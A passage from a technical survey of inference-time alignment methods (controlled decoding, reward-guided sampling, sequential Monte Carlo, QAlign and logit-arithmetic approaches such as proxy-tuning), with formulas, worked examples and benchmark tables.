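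where the average is over completions that π_ref writes after z. Controlled decoding has exp(E[r]/β) in place of E[exp(r/β)]. The two are equal only if every completion earns the same reward. Otherwise the exact factor is larger, and the difference grows with the spread of rewards.

Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 0.5, while another leads to a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both have an expected reward of 0.5, so controlled decoding treats them alike. With β = 0.25, the exact factor is e² ≈ 7.4 for the first token and (1 + e⁴)/2 ≈ 27.8 for the second. This favours the second by about 3.8 to 1.

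The exact rule favours the uncertain token because it accounts for later steering. After that token, the tilted distribution reaches the good ending 98% of the time. V is calculated as if the unmodified model finishes the answer, so it understates what a guided model can achieve. This hardly matters when guidance is weak. At β = 2, the exact rule favours the uncertain token by only 3%, compared with 74 to 1 at β = 0.1.

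The exact factor is hard to compute because, as Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, the number of completions to sum over grows exponentially with length. Estimating the factor from samples is also difficult when β is small, because a few rare, high-scoring completions dominate the average. Errors in these estimates can compound over a long answer because a plain guided decoder never revises earlier tokens, so some sampling methods add backtracking.

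### Controlled decoding against training and selection

Mudgal and colleagues tested controlled decoding on PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model. They compared it with best-of-n and three training methods: DPO, its variant IPO, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm commonly used for RLHF.

The first test used response length as the reward. Token-by-token guidance gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than all three training methods. Blockwise selection with CD-Q did better still, matching best-of-n. With 6 candidates per block, it reached about the same length and divergence as best-of-50. Results like this are the basis for the claim that blockwise selection can achieve equal reward with up to ten times fewer samples.

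However, length is an unusually easy reward because a program can measure it without error. When a larger language model judged dialogue for helpfulness and harmlessness, token-by-token guidance improved little on the baselines. Blockwise selection improved the answers substantially but did not match best-of-n. On summaries, blockwise CD-Q beat IPO but again fell short of best-of-n.

One likely reason is that the value functions were less accurate than the reward model they had learned from. On held-out pairs of complete dialogue responses, the reward model picked the preferred one 71% of the time, and both value functions did so about 63% of the time. Larger blocks also gave better trade-offs, up to 32 tokens, the largest size tested.

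Guidance needed fewer candidates when combined with training. At about 5 nats of total divergence, a DPO-trained model with 8 candidates per block did as well as the model without DPO did with 32. But on the dialogue task, blockwise selection was no better than best-of-n when both used the DPO-trained model and 4 candidates.

The value function also worked on two other PaLM 2 models without retraining, which suggests that related models can share one. Rashid and colleagues argue that each new base model needs its own, since V is by definition an average over that model's completions. Developers can also combine the value functions of several rewards when the model runs.

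### Whether a reward model can score half an answer

The main objection to ARGS is that the Bradley–Terry loss compares only complete answers, so it does not directly constrain the scores of incomplete ones. Rashid and colleagues proved that a reward model can minimise this loss and still assign any score to a prefix. In the extreme case, every prefix scores zero, so ARGS does not affect sampling until the last token.

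The theorem shows only what the loss permits, so a real network might still score prefixes sensibly. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested this on seven reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models scored the preferred answer higher 84% to 94% of the time when the two answers were complete. Halfway through the answers, that fell to between 48% and 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

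As a remedy, Rashid and colleagues propose training on prefixes. They treat each prefix of the preferred answer as better than the prefix of the same length from the rejected answer. A preferred answer may begin badly, but with enough data, the difference between two prefix scores reflects the probability that the first prefix belongs to the better complete answer.

Their method, PARGS, uses this reward in the ARGS formula and samples from the result. The table gives average scores from a separate reward model, which are comparable only within a column. UltraFeedback is a collection of varied instructions.

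| Method | Summaries (GPT-2 large) | Dialogue (Llama-2-7B) | UltraFeedback (Zephyr-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled decoding, token by token | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |

Training on prefixes clearly helped on summaries, where PARGS came close to PPO's score of 2.41. On dialogue and UltraFeedback, PARGS improved only a little on ARGS, and best-of-10 scored much higher. GPT-4, as judge, also preferred best-of-10 to PARGS, by 53% to 36% on dialogue and 52% to 29% on UltraFeedback. PARGS does not follow the exact rule either. Rashid and colleagues proved that each of its steps corresponds to a ratio of two different RLHF policies, one for prefixes of the current length and one for prefixes a token shorter.

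GenARM, also from 2024, learns an autoregressive reward model, which scores text one token at a time, as a language model predicts it.

Nikulkov keeps the standard loss on complete answers and adds two terms, which closely resemble the two losses of controlled decoding. The first term penalises the squared difference between the score at each prefix and the final score. It matches CD-FUDGE, with the model's own final score as the target. The second penalises the squared difference between the scores at neighbouring tokens. It resembles CD-Q but uses the actual next token instead of an average over the vocabulary.

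With these terms, accuracy halfway through the answer rose from 60.1% to 88.9% for the 32-billion-parameter model and from 51.1% to 84.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on complete answers barely changed. The smaller models gained less, and one with 1.7 billion parameters improved only from 52.3% to 57.6%. In one example, the task was to list the first ten Fibonacci numbers, and the response had 10 where 8 belonged. The new model's score dropped sharply at that token and partly recovered as correct numbers followed.

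This answers much of the objection about arbitrary scores. But the halfway test compares two quite different half-answers, whereas a guided decoder compares prefixes that differ only in their last token. The values of such prefixes usually differ much less, so the same error matters more. This may also be why Mudgal and colleagues got better results with blocks than with single tokens.

Newer tests show how unreliable a learned value function can be. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied plain controlled decoding to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model already tuned to follow instructions. They trained the value function on 10,000 dialogue prompts with 10 responses each. With one reward model, stronger guidance made the answers steadily worse. With another, the best setting raised the average reward by only 0.06, which they considered indistinguishable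 from noise. Doubling the training data or changing the learning rate or the design of the value function did not help.

Controlled decoding did work on another model, Qwen3-8B, raising its average reward on the same dialogue dataset from 2.76 to 3.09. ARGS did better on both models, raising Qwen's reward to 3.23 and Llama's from −0.24 to 1.87, even though it scores prefixes in the way that Rashid and colleagues criticise. Wang and colleagues suggest that the value function failed to generalise from its training prompts to new ones, a problem that ARGS avoids by using the reward model directly. Their version of ARGS also adds an end-of-text marker to each prefix before scoring it. The reward model therefore scores something that looks like a short finished answer, which may give more meaningful scores than Nikulkov's halfway readings.

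Neither result is conclusive. Wang and colleagues trained a value function on the language model's last hidden layer, whereas Mudgal and colleagues fine-tuned a whole second model. ARGS's higher rewards did not always mean better answers. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the guidance on Qwen3-8B, the reward kept rising, but GPT-4 rated the guided answers at least as good as the unguided ones less than 40% of the time.

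### Guiding only where the model is uncertain

If most tokens make little difference to the final reward, a decoder can leave them unguided. The method in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (GGRO) intervenes only where the next token is uncertain. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token distribution, −Σ_z p(z)·log p(z). A typical threshold is 1.5 nats, about the entropy of an even choice between four or five tokens.

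When uncertainty is above the threshold, GGRO inserts a "nudging" token. To choose it, GGRO computes the gradient of the reward with respect to the token at that position. This gives a rough estimate, for the whole vocabulary at once, of how replacing the token would change the reward. The language model then continues writing until it reaches the next uncertain position. GGRO produces fewer than ten versions of this segment and keeps the one with the highest reward.

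The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the attack, the attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer for the model to continue. ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro are sets of exam-style questions.

| Method | Attacks that succeed | ARC-Challenge accuracy | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 54.0% | 84.0% | 44.1% |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 92.0% | 51.4% |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 92.8% | 52.5% |
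| GGRO | 26.2% | 94.3% | 54.0% |

GGRO refused 3.6% of harmless requests, compared with 0.4% for best-of-64 and 6.0% for the unguided model. With a 3-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model, its advantage in blocking attacks nearly disappeared, with 59.4% of attacks succeeding compared with 60.5% for the next-best method. GGRO also scores unfinished answers with an ordinary reward model, so the objection to ARGS applies to it too.

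Much of GGRO's gain came from choosing between segments, as blockwise best-of-K does. Without the gradients, GGRO still reached 52.9% on MMLU-Pro. The gradients mattered more against attacks, where removing them raised the success rate from 26% to 38%. On a sample of 100 harmful prompts, nudging tokens made up 9.7% of the text at the 1.5-nat threshold, and 26% of attacks succeeded. A lower threshold raised the share of nudging tokens to 16.2% but cut the success rate only to 25%. A higher threshold reduced the share to 6.3% and raised the success rate to 38%.

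## The case for treating alignment as a sampling problem

Plain guided decoding depends on its value function at every token and never revises earlier tokens. Sampling methods also use value functions or reward models, but they add weighting, resampling or revision, so their finished answers can follow the tilted distribution even if the guidance is inaccurate.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues for aiming at that distribution. Bayesian inference multiplies a prior distribution by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the result to get a posterior. In alignment, π_ref is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood and the tilted distribution is the posterior. Without the KL penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-reward response, so a model asked for a story would always tell the same one, even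 with a perfect reward and perfect training. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the aim should be described as matching a distribution, not maximising reward.

The sampling view separates the choice of a target distribution from the method used to reach it. The target need not come from a reward model. For example, a developer could give every text containing a banned word a probability of zero and leave the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. A system can fail because the target does not capture what people want, or because its outputs do not follow the target. In RLHF, the second failure lowers the objective below its maximum by exactly β·KL(π ‖ π_tilt).

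The theory does not account for everything that happens in training. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain why reward in RLHF grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence.

### How small errors compound

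Guided decoding samples exactly from the tilted distribution if it weights each prefix by W(x, y₁…y_t), the average of exp(r/β) over completions sampled from π_ref. In practice, the decoder has only an estimate, Ŵ. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of small errors in this estimate, using an example with a three-letter alphabet.

The reference model generates strings of H letters, where each letter is a, b or c with equal probability. A string is acceptable if it contains no c, so the target gives equal probability to every string of a's and b's. If a prefix of length t contains no c, its exact weight is (2/3)^(H−t), the chance that the remaining letters also avoid c. If the estimate of this weight is 10% too high whenever the prefix ends in a, the decoder chooses a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%.

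The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. Here it is about 19% for strings of 100 letters, 55% for 1,000 and 98% for 10,000. Every string still avoids c, so checking the reward would not reveal the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for an error of ε and strings of length H, the distance grows at least in proportion to ε√H until it nears its maximum.

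A late signal can also make guided decoding fail. In the second example, the estimate reflects each token only after the next one has been written, so it can't help the decoder choose the current token, and the decoder just reproduces the reference model. But the estimate does show whether the previous token was a good choice, which would be useful to a decoder that could go back.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, found a related problem when combining two prompts. They looked for GPT-2 completions that were likely after both "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying the two probabilities token by token favoured "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word after both openings. Multiplying the probabilities of whole completions favoured "Carl Sagan". The whole-completion scores correlated at 0.958 with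 the model's probabilities for the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is", compared with 0.090 for the token-level scores.

### Weighting and resampling partial answers

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) generates a population of N partial answers, called particles. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes it as a cycle of three operations: extend each particle, update its weight, and resample if the weights have become too unequal. If π_ref writes the extensions, the update multiplies each particle's weight by

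Ŵ(x, y₁…y_t) / Ŵ(x, y₁…y_{t−1})

At the last token, the true exp(r/β) replaces the numerator. Multiplying these ratios along a whole answer cancels every intermediate estimate and leaves exp(r/β) divided by a constant. Errors in Ŵ therefore do not change the target, but the sampler needs more particles to come close to it.

Suppose four particles have normalised weights of 70%, 15%, 10% and 5%. The effective sample size, 1/Σw², measures how evenly the weight is spread, and here it is 1.9. A common rule is to resample when it falls below N/2, which is 2 for four particles. The program therefore draws four new particles from the old ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights.

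| Particle | Weight | Expected copies | Chance of no copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 2.8 | 0.8% |
| B | 15% | 0.6 | 52% |
| C | 10% | 0.4 | 66% |
| D | 5% | 0.2 | 81% |

A typical draw is A, A, A, B. The program resets all four weights to 25%, and the three copies of A continue independently. At the end, it returns one particle, chosen with probability proportional to its final weight.

In 2023 Lew and colleagues used SMC to steer language models, with weights that accounted for at most the next few tokens. This suits rules that a program can check as the text appears, but not rewards that depend on the finished answer. For these rewards, *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to estimate W, and calls the estimates twist functions. Its contrastive training method raises the twist on prefixes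 of samples from the target and lowers it on prefixes that are likely under the current twists. The twists can also guide the choice of each token, as in controlled decoding, with SMC weights correcting the remaining error.

Zhao and colleagues also found a way to bound how far the sampler is from the target. Multiplying the average weights from each step gives an estimate of Z(x), the constant in the tilted distribution. The logarithm of this estimate is too low on average in ordinary runs, and too high on average when one particle is forced to follow an exact sample from the target. The gap between the two averages is an upper bound on the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between sampler and target. If the averages were −12.3 and −12.1, for example, the two divergences would total at most 0.2 nats. Computing the higher average requires an exact sample from the target, which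 is often unavailable.

One test simulated a search for rare bad behaviour by requiring a small story-writing model to produce stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Sampling from the model alone could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. SMC with learned twists eventually sampled almost exactly from the target distribution. Using the twists to choose tokens as well cut the number of particles needed by orders of magnitude, and resampling then made no difference.

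The next table compares models trained to match a target with single samples guided by twists toward the same target, without resampling. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) and PPO are training methods, and a second set of twists comes from FUDGE. The first number in each cell is the KL divergence of the method's output from the target, which is high if the method produces text that is rare under the target. The second is the divergence in the other direction, which is high if the method misses text that the target includes. Infilling means writing 15 tokens that lead into a given ending.

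| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |
| FUDGE twists | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.9 / 19.9 |
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |

Contrastive twists were best on reviews, but DPG was clearly better at infilling, where exact target samples were available for training. The three leading methods performed similarly on toxic stories. These results do not show that sampling generally follows the target better than training does.

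### SMC against best-of-n

*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared SMC and best-of-n on Math500, a set of competition mathematics questions. Each method used 32 samples and ran 100 times per problem. SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-n on all but a few problems. The two methods did not use exactly equal compute, because SMC also scores partial solutions. *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) matched the compute budgets, using models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. SMC's text was more predictable to another language model than best-of-n's, but this measures fluency rather than alignment.

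The mathematics result is weaker support for faithful sampling than it seems. Golowich and colleagues had SMC return its highest-scoring final particle, so the method was partly a search for high scores. They also varied how sharply the scoring model separated good partial solutions from bad ones. On ten problems, settings that took the intermediate distributions further from the target often gave higher accuracy, even when the program returned a random particle. They suspect that sharper scores remove more wrong solutions but also some right ones. This would be a net benefit if one correct answer is enough.

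In a controlled test where they knew the target exactly, accurate value estimates did predict accurate sampling. Their theory bounds the total variation distance from the target by

√(H²·C·(D + 1)/N)

H is the number of steps, C is the largest factor by which the target multiplies the probability of any next step, and D measures the error in the value estimates. With 20 steps, C = 2 and perfect estimates, it takes 80,000 particles to guarantee a distance of 10%. This is a worst-case bound, but some dependence on length is unavoidable. Even with perfect estimates, SMC can need a number of particles proportional to √H, while plain guided decoding is exact with one sample.

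### Revising a finished answer

QAlign, the method in *Sample, Don't Search*, needs no value function because it scores only complete answers. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes repeated random changes to a sample so that, in the long run, each answer appears as often as the target requires. Starting from an answer y, QAlign picks a position at random, keeps the text before it and lets the reference model rewrite the rest. It accepts the new answer y′ with probability

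min{1, exp((r(x, y′) − r(x, y))/β)·|y|/|y′|}

where |y| is the length of y in tokens. Otherwise it keeps y. The reference model's probabilities cancel because that same model proposed the change, so QAlign also works with models that developers can only sample from. With β = 0.5, a new answer of equal length that scores half a point lower has a 37% chance of acceptance. These occasional steps down let the chain leave a good answer to look for others.

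After many steps, QAlign returns the most common final answer or, for open-ended tasks, the response most similar to the others. The table shows accuracy with 1,024 samples per question. The first four rows use the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model before preference training, and the last row uses the version trained with DPO. Weighted voting draws samples from the reference model and weights each vote by exp(r/β).

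| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 31.6% | 74.3% | 45.3% | 57.1% | 59.3% |
| Majority vote | 49.4% | 86.3% | 43.7% | 59.4% | 72.6% |
| Weighted vote | 53.0% | 85.2% | 46.1% | 62.2% | 49.5% |
| QAlign | 58.0% | 87.8% | 51.5% | 62.5% | 75.4% |
| DPO, majority vote | 55.8% | 87.9% | 45.4% | 62.7% | 76.2% |

Comparing QAlign with best-of-n mixes the effects of sampling and voting, since only QAlign takes a vote. Weighted voting is a fairer comparison because it uses the same reward and targets the same distribution. QAlign's lead over weighted voting comes from better sampling, and it is large on three of the five tests. QAlign clearly beat the DPO model on MATH500 and TruthfulQA but was slightly behind on the other three tests.

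With a reward model trained specifically for school mathematics, best-of-n initially had a lower error rate than QAlign on GSM8K. As the number of samples grew, best-of-n's error rate began to rise, while QAlign's kept falling.

### Going back a token

Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB, generates text by a random walk that can delete tokens as well as add them. At each step it makes no change with probability ½. Otherwise it deletes the last token, with weight Ŵ(x, y₁…y_t), or adds a token z, with weight π_ref(z|x, y₁…y_t)·Ŵ(x, y₁…y_t z).

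In the three-letter example, let v be the exact weight of a prefix made of a's and b's. Adding a or b raises the weight to 1.5v because one fewer letter remains, and multiplying by the reference probability of 1/3 gives each option 0.5v. Adding c has weight zero, and deleting has weight v. When the walk moves, it deletes 50% of the time and adds a or b 25% of the time each. If the estimate is 10% too high for prefixes ending in a, the walk adds a more often than b, but it also deletes 51.2% of the time after an a, compared with 48.8% after a b.

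For complete answers, these effects cancel. In the long run, the walk moves between a prefix and its extension y equally often in both directions, at a rate proportional to π_ref(y)·Ŵ(y). A complete answer connects only to the prefix one token shorter, and VGB uses the true exp(r/β) for complete answers. The walk therefore visits each complete answer in proportion to π_ref·exp(r/β), even if the estimates Ŵ for shorter prefixes are wrong.

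The proof that this happens quickly assumes the estimates stay within a constant factor of the truth. Even then, the number of steps grows at least with the square of the answer's length, so a 100-token answer may take on the order of 10,000 steps. The walk must take these steps one after another, while SMC can run its particles in parallel.

The experiments used small models, and VGB stopped at the first complete answer, which saves time but loses the exact guarantee. On the three-letter task with a trained value function, VGB stayed closer to the target than token-by-token sampling did, and its advantage grew with length. When a 500-million-parameter model wrote test cases for code, VGB matched the target's spread of lengths better (an error of 70 against 92) but did no better on object types. GPT-4o-mini also rated VGB's sentences as more coherent when the task was to avoid the letter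 e. None of these tests used a reward learned from human preferences.

### Lost ancestors, costly estimates and wrong rewards

Resampling can leave SMC with many copies of one early guess. In the four-particle example, only two originals survive on average, yet the effective sample size returns to its maximum of 4. Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Lineages Alive*, counted survivors on school mathematics problems with two masked diffusion language models. On average, 5.2 of the 16 original particles had descendants at the end with one model and 1.1 with the other, so the second model was in effect exploring a single solution.

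Their remedy stops any weight from falling too far before resampling and leaves the weights unequal afterward, with the largest at most 5.8 times the smallest. The share of problems with at least one correct particle rose by 1.8 to 25.6 percentage points in all 12 settings tested, and final accuracy rose in 11 of them. However, raising the lowest weights slightly changes the target, so some of the gain comes from less faithful sampling. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) used the same resampling rule without changing the target and produced at least one correct particle for more problems in 13 of 15 settings.

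Good twists also require a lot of training. Zhao and colleagues used one opening for the toxic stories and another for the reviews, but a deployed system needs twists that work for any prompt. In *Sampling for Quality*, Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) avoid training by sampling short continuations when they need an estimate. They do this only for low-reward duplicates, which they revise much as QAlign does. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, they scored 87.8% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 78.4% on MATH500, ahead of best-of-n and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

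Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, object that SMC at least doubles the computation for every request because it needs two or more particles. Their method accepts or rejects one step at a time, and on a diffusion language model it matched best-of-n's alignment with 20% to 40% fewer queries. It still requires a learned estimate of W. If rewards lie between −R and R, their bound on the effect of errors in that estimate includes a factor of e^(2R/β)/2, so the guarantee weakens as the reward's influence grows. The factor is 3.7 for R/β = 1 and about 11,000 for R/β = 5.

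No sampler can correct a wrong reward. If the reward model overrates an answer by 2 points, the tilted distribution at β = 0.5 multiplies that answer's odds by about 55, and a better sampler reproduces the error more accurately. But this factor stays fixed as computation increases, whereas best-of-n favours high scores more strongly with every extra sample. The school-mathematics reward model was less reliable on GSM-Symbolic, a variant of GSM8K with altered numbers and irrelevant details. There, QAlign needed a large computing budget to match a majority vote that ignored the reward.

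## The case for borrowing the effect of tuning from a smaller model

Guided decoding and sampling both need a reward model or a value function. Logit arithmetic replaces these with ordinary language models. It takes the difference between a small model's next-token predictions before and after tuning, and adds it to the predictions of a large model. Developers then need to tune only the small model, or they can download a suitable pair of tuned and untuned models.

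### Experts and anti-experts

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, steered GPT-2 with two further copies of GPT-2. They fine-tuned one on non-toxic online comments (the expert) and the other on toxic ones (the anti-expert). If s, s⁺ and s⁻ are the logits of the main model, the expert and the anti-expert, the next token comes from

softmax(s + α·(s⁺ − s⁻))

This multiplies each token's probability by (p⁺/p⁻)^α and rescales. What the copies share largely cancels out, as with GeDi's two modes. The decoder first applies top-p filtering to the main model's distribution, then reweights only the tokens that remain, so steering cannot bring back very unlikely words.

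The table gives results for harmless prompts with α = 2. An automatic classifier judged toxicity. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under a larger GPT-2 model, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

| Method | At least one toxic text in 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
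| DExperts, small pair | 11.8% | 38.2 |
| DExperts, large pair | 12.8% | 32.4 |

The expert alone was only slightly less toxic than GPT-2, so most of the improvement came from the contrast. The smallest pair worked as well as the largest, and a pair trained on only about 650 toxic comments reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level. Human raters saw a smaller difference. They judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse, perhaps because two randomly chosen continuations of a harmless prompt are often both harmless.

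### A pair of models as a reward

*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) derives the same formula from the RLHF objective. In that objective, a reward determines the best tuned model. Conversely, a tuned model and its untuned original define a reward, because any tuned model, however its developers trained it, is the exact optimum for the reward β·log(π_tuned/π_ref).

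Emulated fine-tuning takes this reward from a small pair and uses it to tilt a large base model:

π(y|x) ∝ π_large(y|x)·π_small-tuned(y|x)/π_small(y|x)

The β in the reward cancels the β in the tilt. For a single token, the result is the DExperts formula with α = 1. Here is an example with three tokens.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Small base model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
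| Small tuned model | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Ratio of small tuned to small base | 0.4 | 2 | 1 |
| Large model after tilting | 25.5% | 63.8% | 10.6% |

Tuning doubled the small model's probability for b, so the formula doubles the large model's weight on b before rescaling. Tuning left c unchanged, so c stays near the large model's 10%, not the small model's 20%. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the aim with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model answers with a place but names the wrong city. The large base model has learned the right city but may answer with a year. The combination gives the right city.

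The formula is exact only for whole answers. In practice the decoder applies it one token at a time, which can give a different result, as it did when Chan and colleagues combined two prompts. A large model tuned on the same data also might not learn the same reward as the small one.

### How much of real tuning it recovers

In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) called the formula proxy-tuning and tested it on Meta's Llama 2 models. They steered base models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, using the 7-billion-parameter chat model as the expert and its base version as the anti-expert. The table gives the results for the 70-billion-parameter model. GSM consists of school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions.

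| Test | 70B base | 7B chat | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, win rate | 3.7% | 82.5% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| GSM, correct | 9.6% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Toxic continuations | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3% | 55.9% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 53.9% | 81.3% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

On average, proxy-tuning closed 88.1% of the gap between the base and chat models at this size, and 91.1% at 13 billion parameters. These averages overstate the method's benefit, because the 7-billion-parameter chat model would close about 76% of the gap at the larger size by itself. On mathematics, proxy-tuning closed only 53%.

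Proxy-tuning beat direct tuning on written answers to TruthfulQA, with 92.3% of its answers true, compared with 85.8% for the 70-billion-parameter chat model. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing the weights can damage knowledge that proxy-tuning leaves intact. Some of the gain may also come from declining to answer. In a test with the 13-billion-parameter model, raising α kept making answers more truthful, but informativeness peaked at α = 0.4 and then fell as the model declined more questions.

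Proxy-tuning worked less well for code. With a 7-billion-parameter code model as the expert, the steered models usually scored no better than the expert alone. On one set of Python problems, the steered 70-billion-parameter model solved 70.7%, compared with 68.9% for the expert and 89.2% for a directly tuned 70-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues suspect that more general pretraining adds little once a model has specialised in a field.

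When developers have the weights, they can also use LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. At 70 billion parameters, LoRA scored higher than proxy-tuning on trivia questions (75.3% against 62.7%) and on GSM (63.0% against 53.9%), but training took about 15 times as long as fully tuning the small expert. At 13 billion parameters, LoRA scored higher on trivia but lower on GSM.

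### Facts, helpfulness and reasoning

Mitchell and colleagues used the formula to vary the sizes of the base model and the tuned pair separately, across the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families. A large base model with a small pair gave nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy that a fully tuned large model had over a small one. Helpfulness depended more on the size of the tuned pair, so a small pair transfers less of the helpfulness that tuning at full size would give.

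GPT-4 judged both qualities, but its fact-checking was imperfect. In a sample of 100 answers, GPT-4 and crowdworkers agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained a factual error. When Mitchell and colleagues checked 30 of the disagreements themselves, they agreed with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

More recent work tries to transfer long reasoning. *ProxyThinker* (2025), which applies the method to questions about images, argues that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies reasoning habits a base model already has, such as checking an answer or backtracking. The shift that tuning produces in a small model might therefore be enough to bring out those habits in a larger one. *RAST* (2025) uses small models tuned by reinforcement learning in the same way. If *ProxyThinker*'s rationale is right, the method, like best-of-n, can only reach answers the larger model could already produce.

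Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, steered Qwen2.5-32B with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Average accuracy on six tests in mathematics, science and coding rose from 35.0% to 42.5%. The small model scored 33.1% on its own, so the combination beat both models. Two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model with full reasoning training averaged 51.7% and 60.2%, so steering closed 45% of the gap to the first and 30% of the gap to the second, much less than in the Llama 2 experiments.

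Steering also made the model sometimes invent contradictions that derailed a sound argument, or fail to recover from a wrong assumption. Zhang and colleagues tried to correct the small model by training it with DPO on problems that only one of the two models had solved. This raised the average to 43.5%, but coding accuracy fell because all the training problems were mathematical.

Steering adds little to a large model that already reasons well. Steering one such model with a small model tuned by reinforcement learning raised its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 45.8% to 47.5%. That is four more correct answers out of 240, from eight attempts at each of 30 problems.

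The small models can also introduce errors through very unlikely tokens. If the small base model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the large base model gives it one in 10,000, the ratio is 100, even if neither estimate is reliable. Mitchell and colleagues tried ignoring the ratio for tokens outside the small tuned model's top-p set. Errors per answer fell from 0.300 to 0.289 at p = 0.95 but rose to 0.352 at p = 0.9, so the filter did not reliably help.

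### Changing the strength of tuning afterward

The same arithmetic works with two models of equal size. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, combined a tuned model with its own reference model to imitate training with a different KL penalty. Dividing β by λ multiplies the exponent r/β by λ. Since exp(r/β) equals the ratio of the tuned model π_β to π_ref, up to a constant, the new optimum is

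π_{β/λ}(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·(π_β(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^λ

For each token, the decoder adds λ times the tuned model's logits to (1−λ) times the reference model's. Setting λ = 0 gives the reference model and λ = 1 the tuned model, while values above 1 strengthen the effect of tuning beyond that of the tuned model. The table applies this formula to the small pair of models from the earlier example.

| λ | a | b | c |
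|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 78.1% | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.5 | 33.6% | 45.1% | 21.3% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 5.4% | 81.1% | 13.5% |

Liu and colleagues checked the approximation against summarisation models that they had retrained at each penalty. The win rates generally agreed well, even for λ above 1, and both methods showed that the original penalty had been too strong. Very high values of λ damaged the text. When asked how to make a fake credit card, a 7-billion-parameter chat model gave instructions at λ = 0 and a clear warning at λ = 1, but its warning became garbled at λ = 10. When asked to rewrite a list of arguments as prose, a model at λ = 5 copied them word for word.

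Running two full-size models doubles decoding time and memory, so Liu and colleagues also suggest using the method to find a good penalty and then retraining once at that value.

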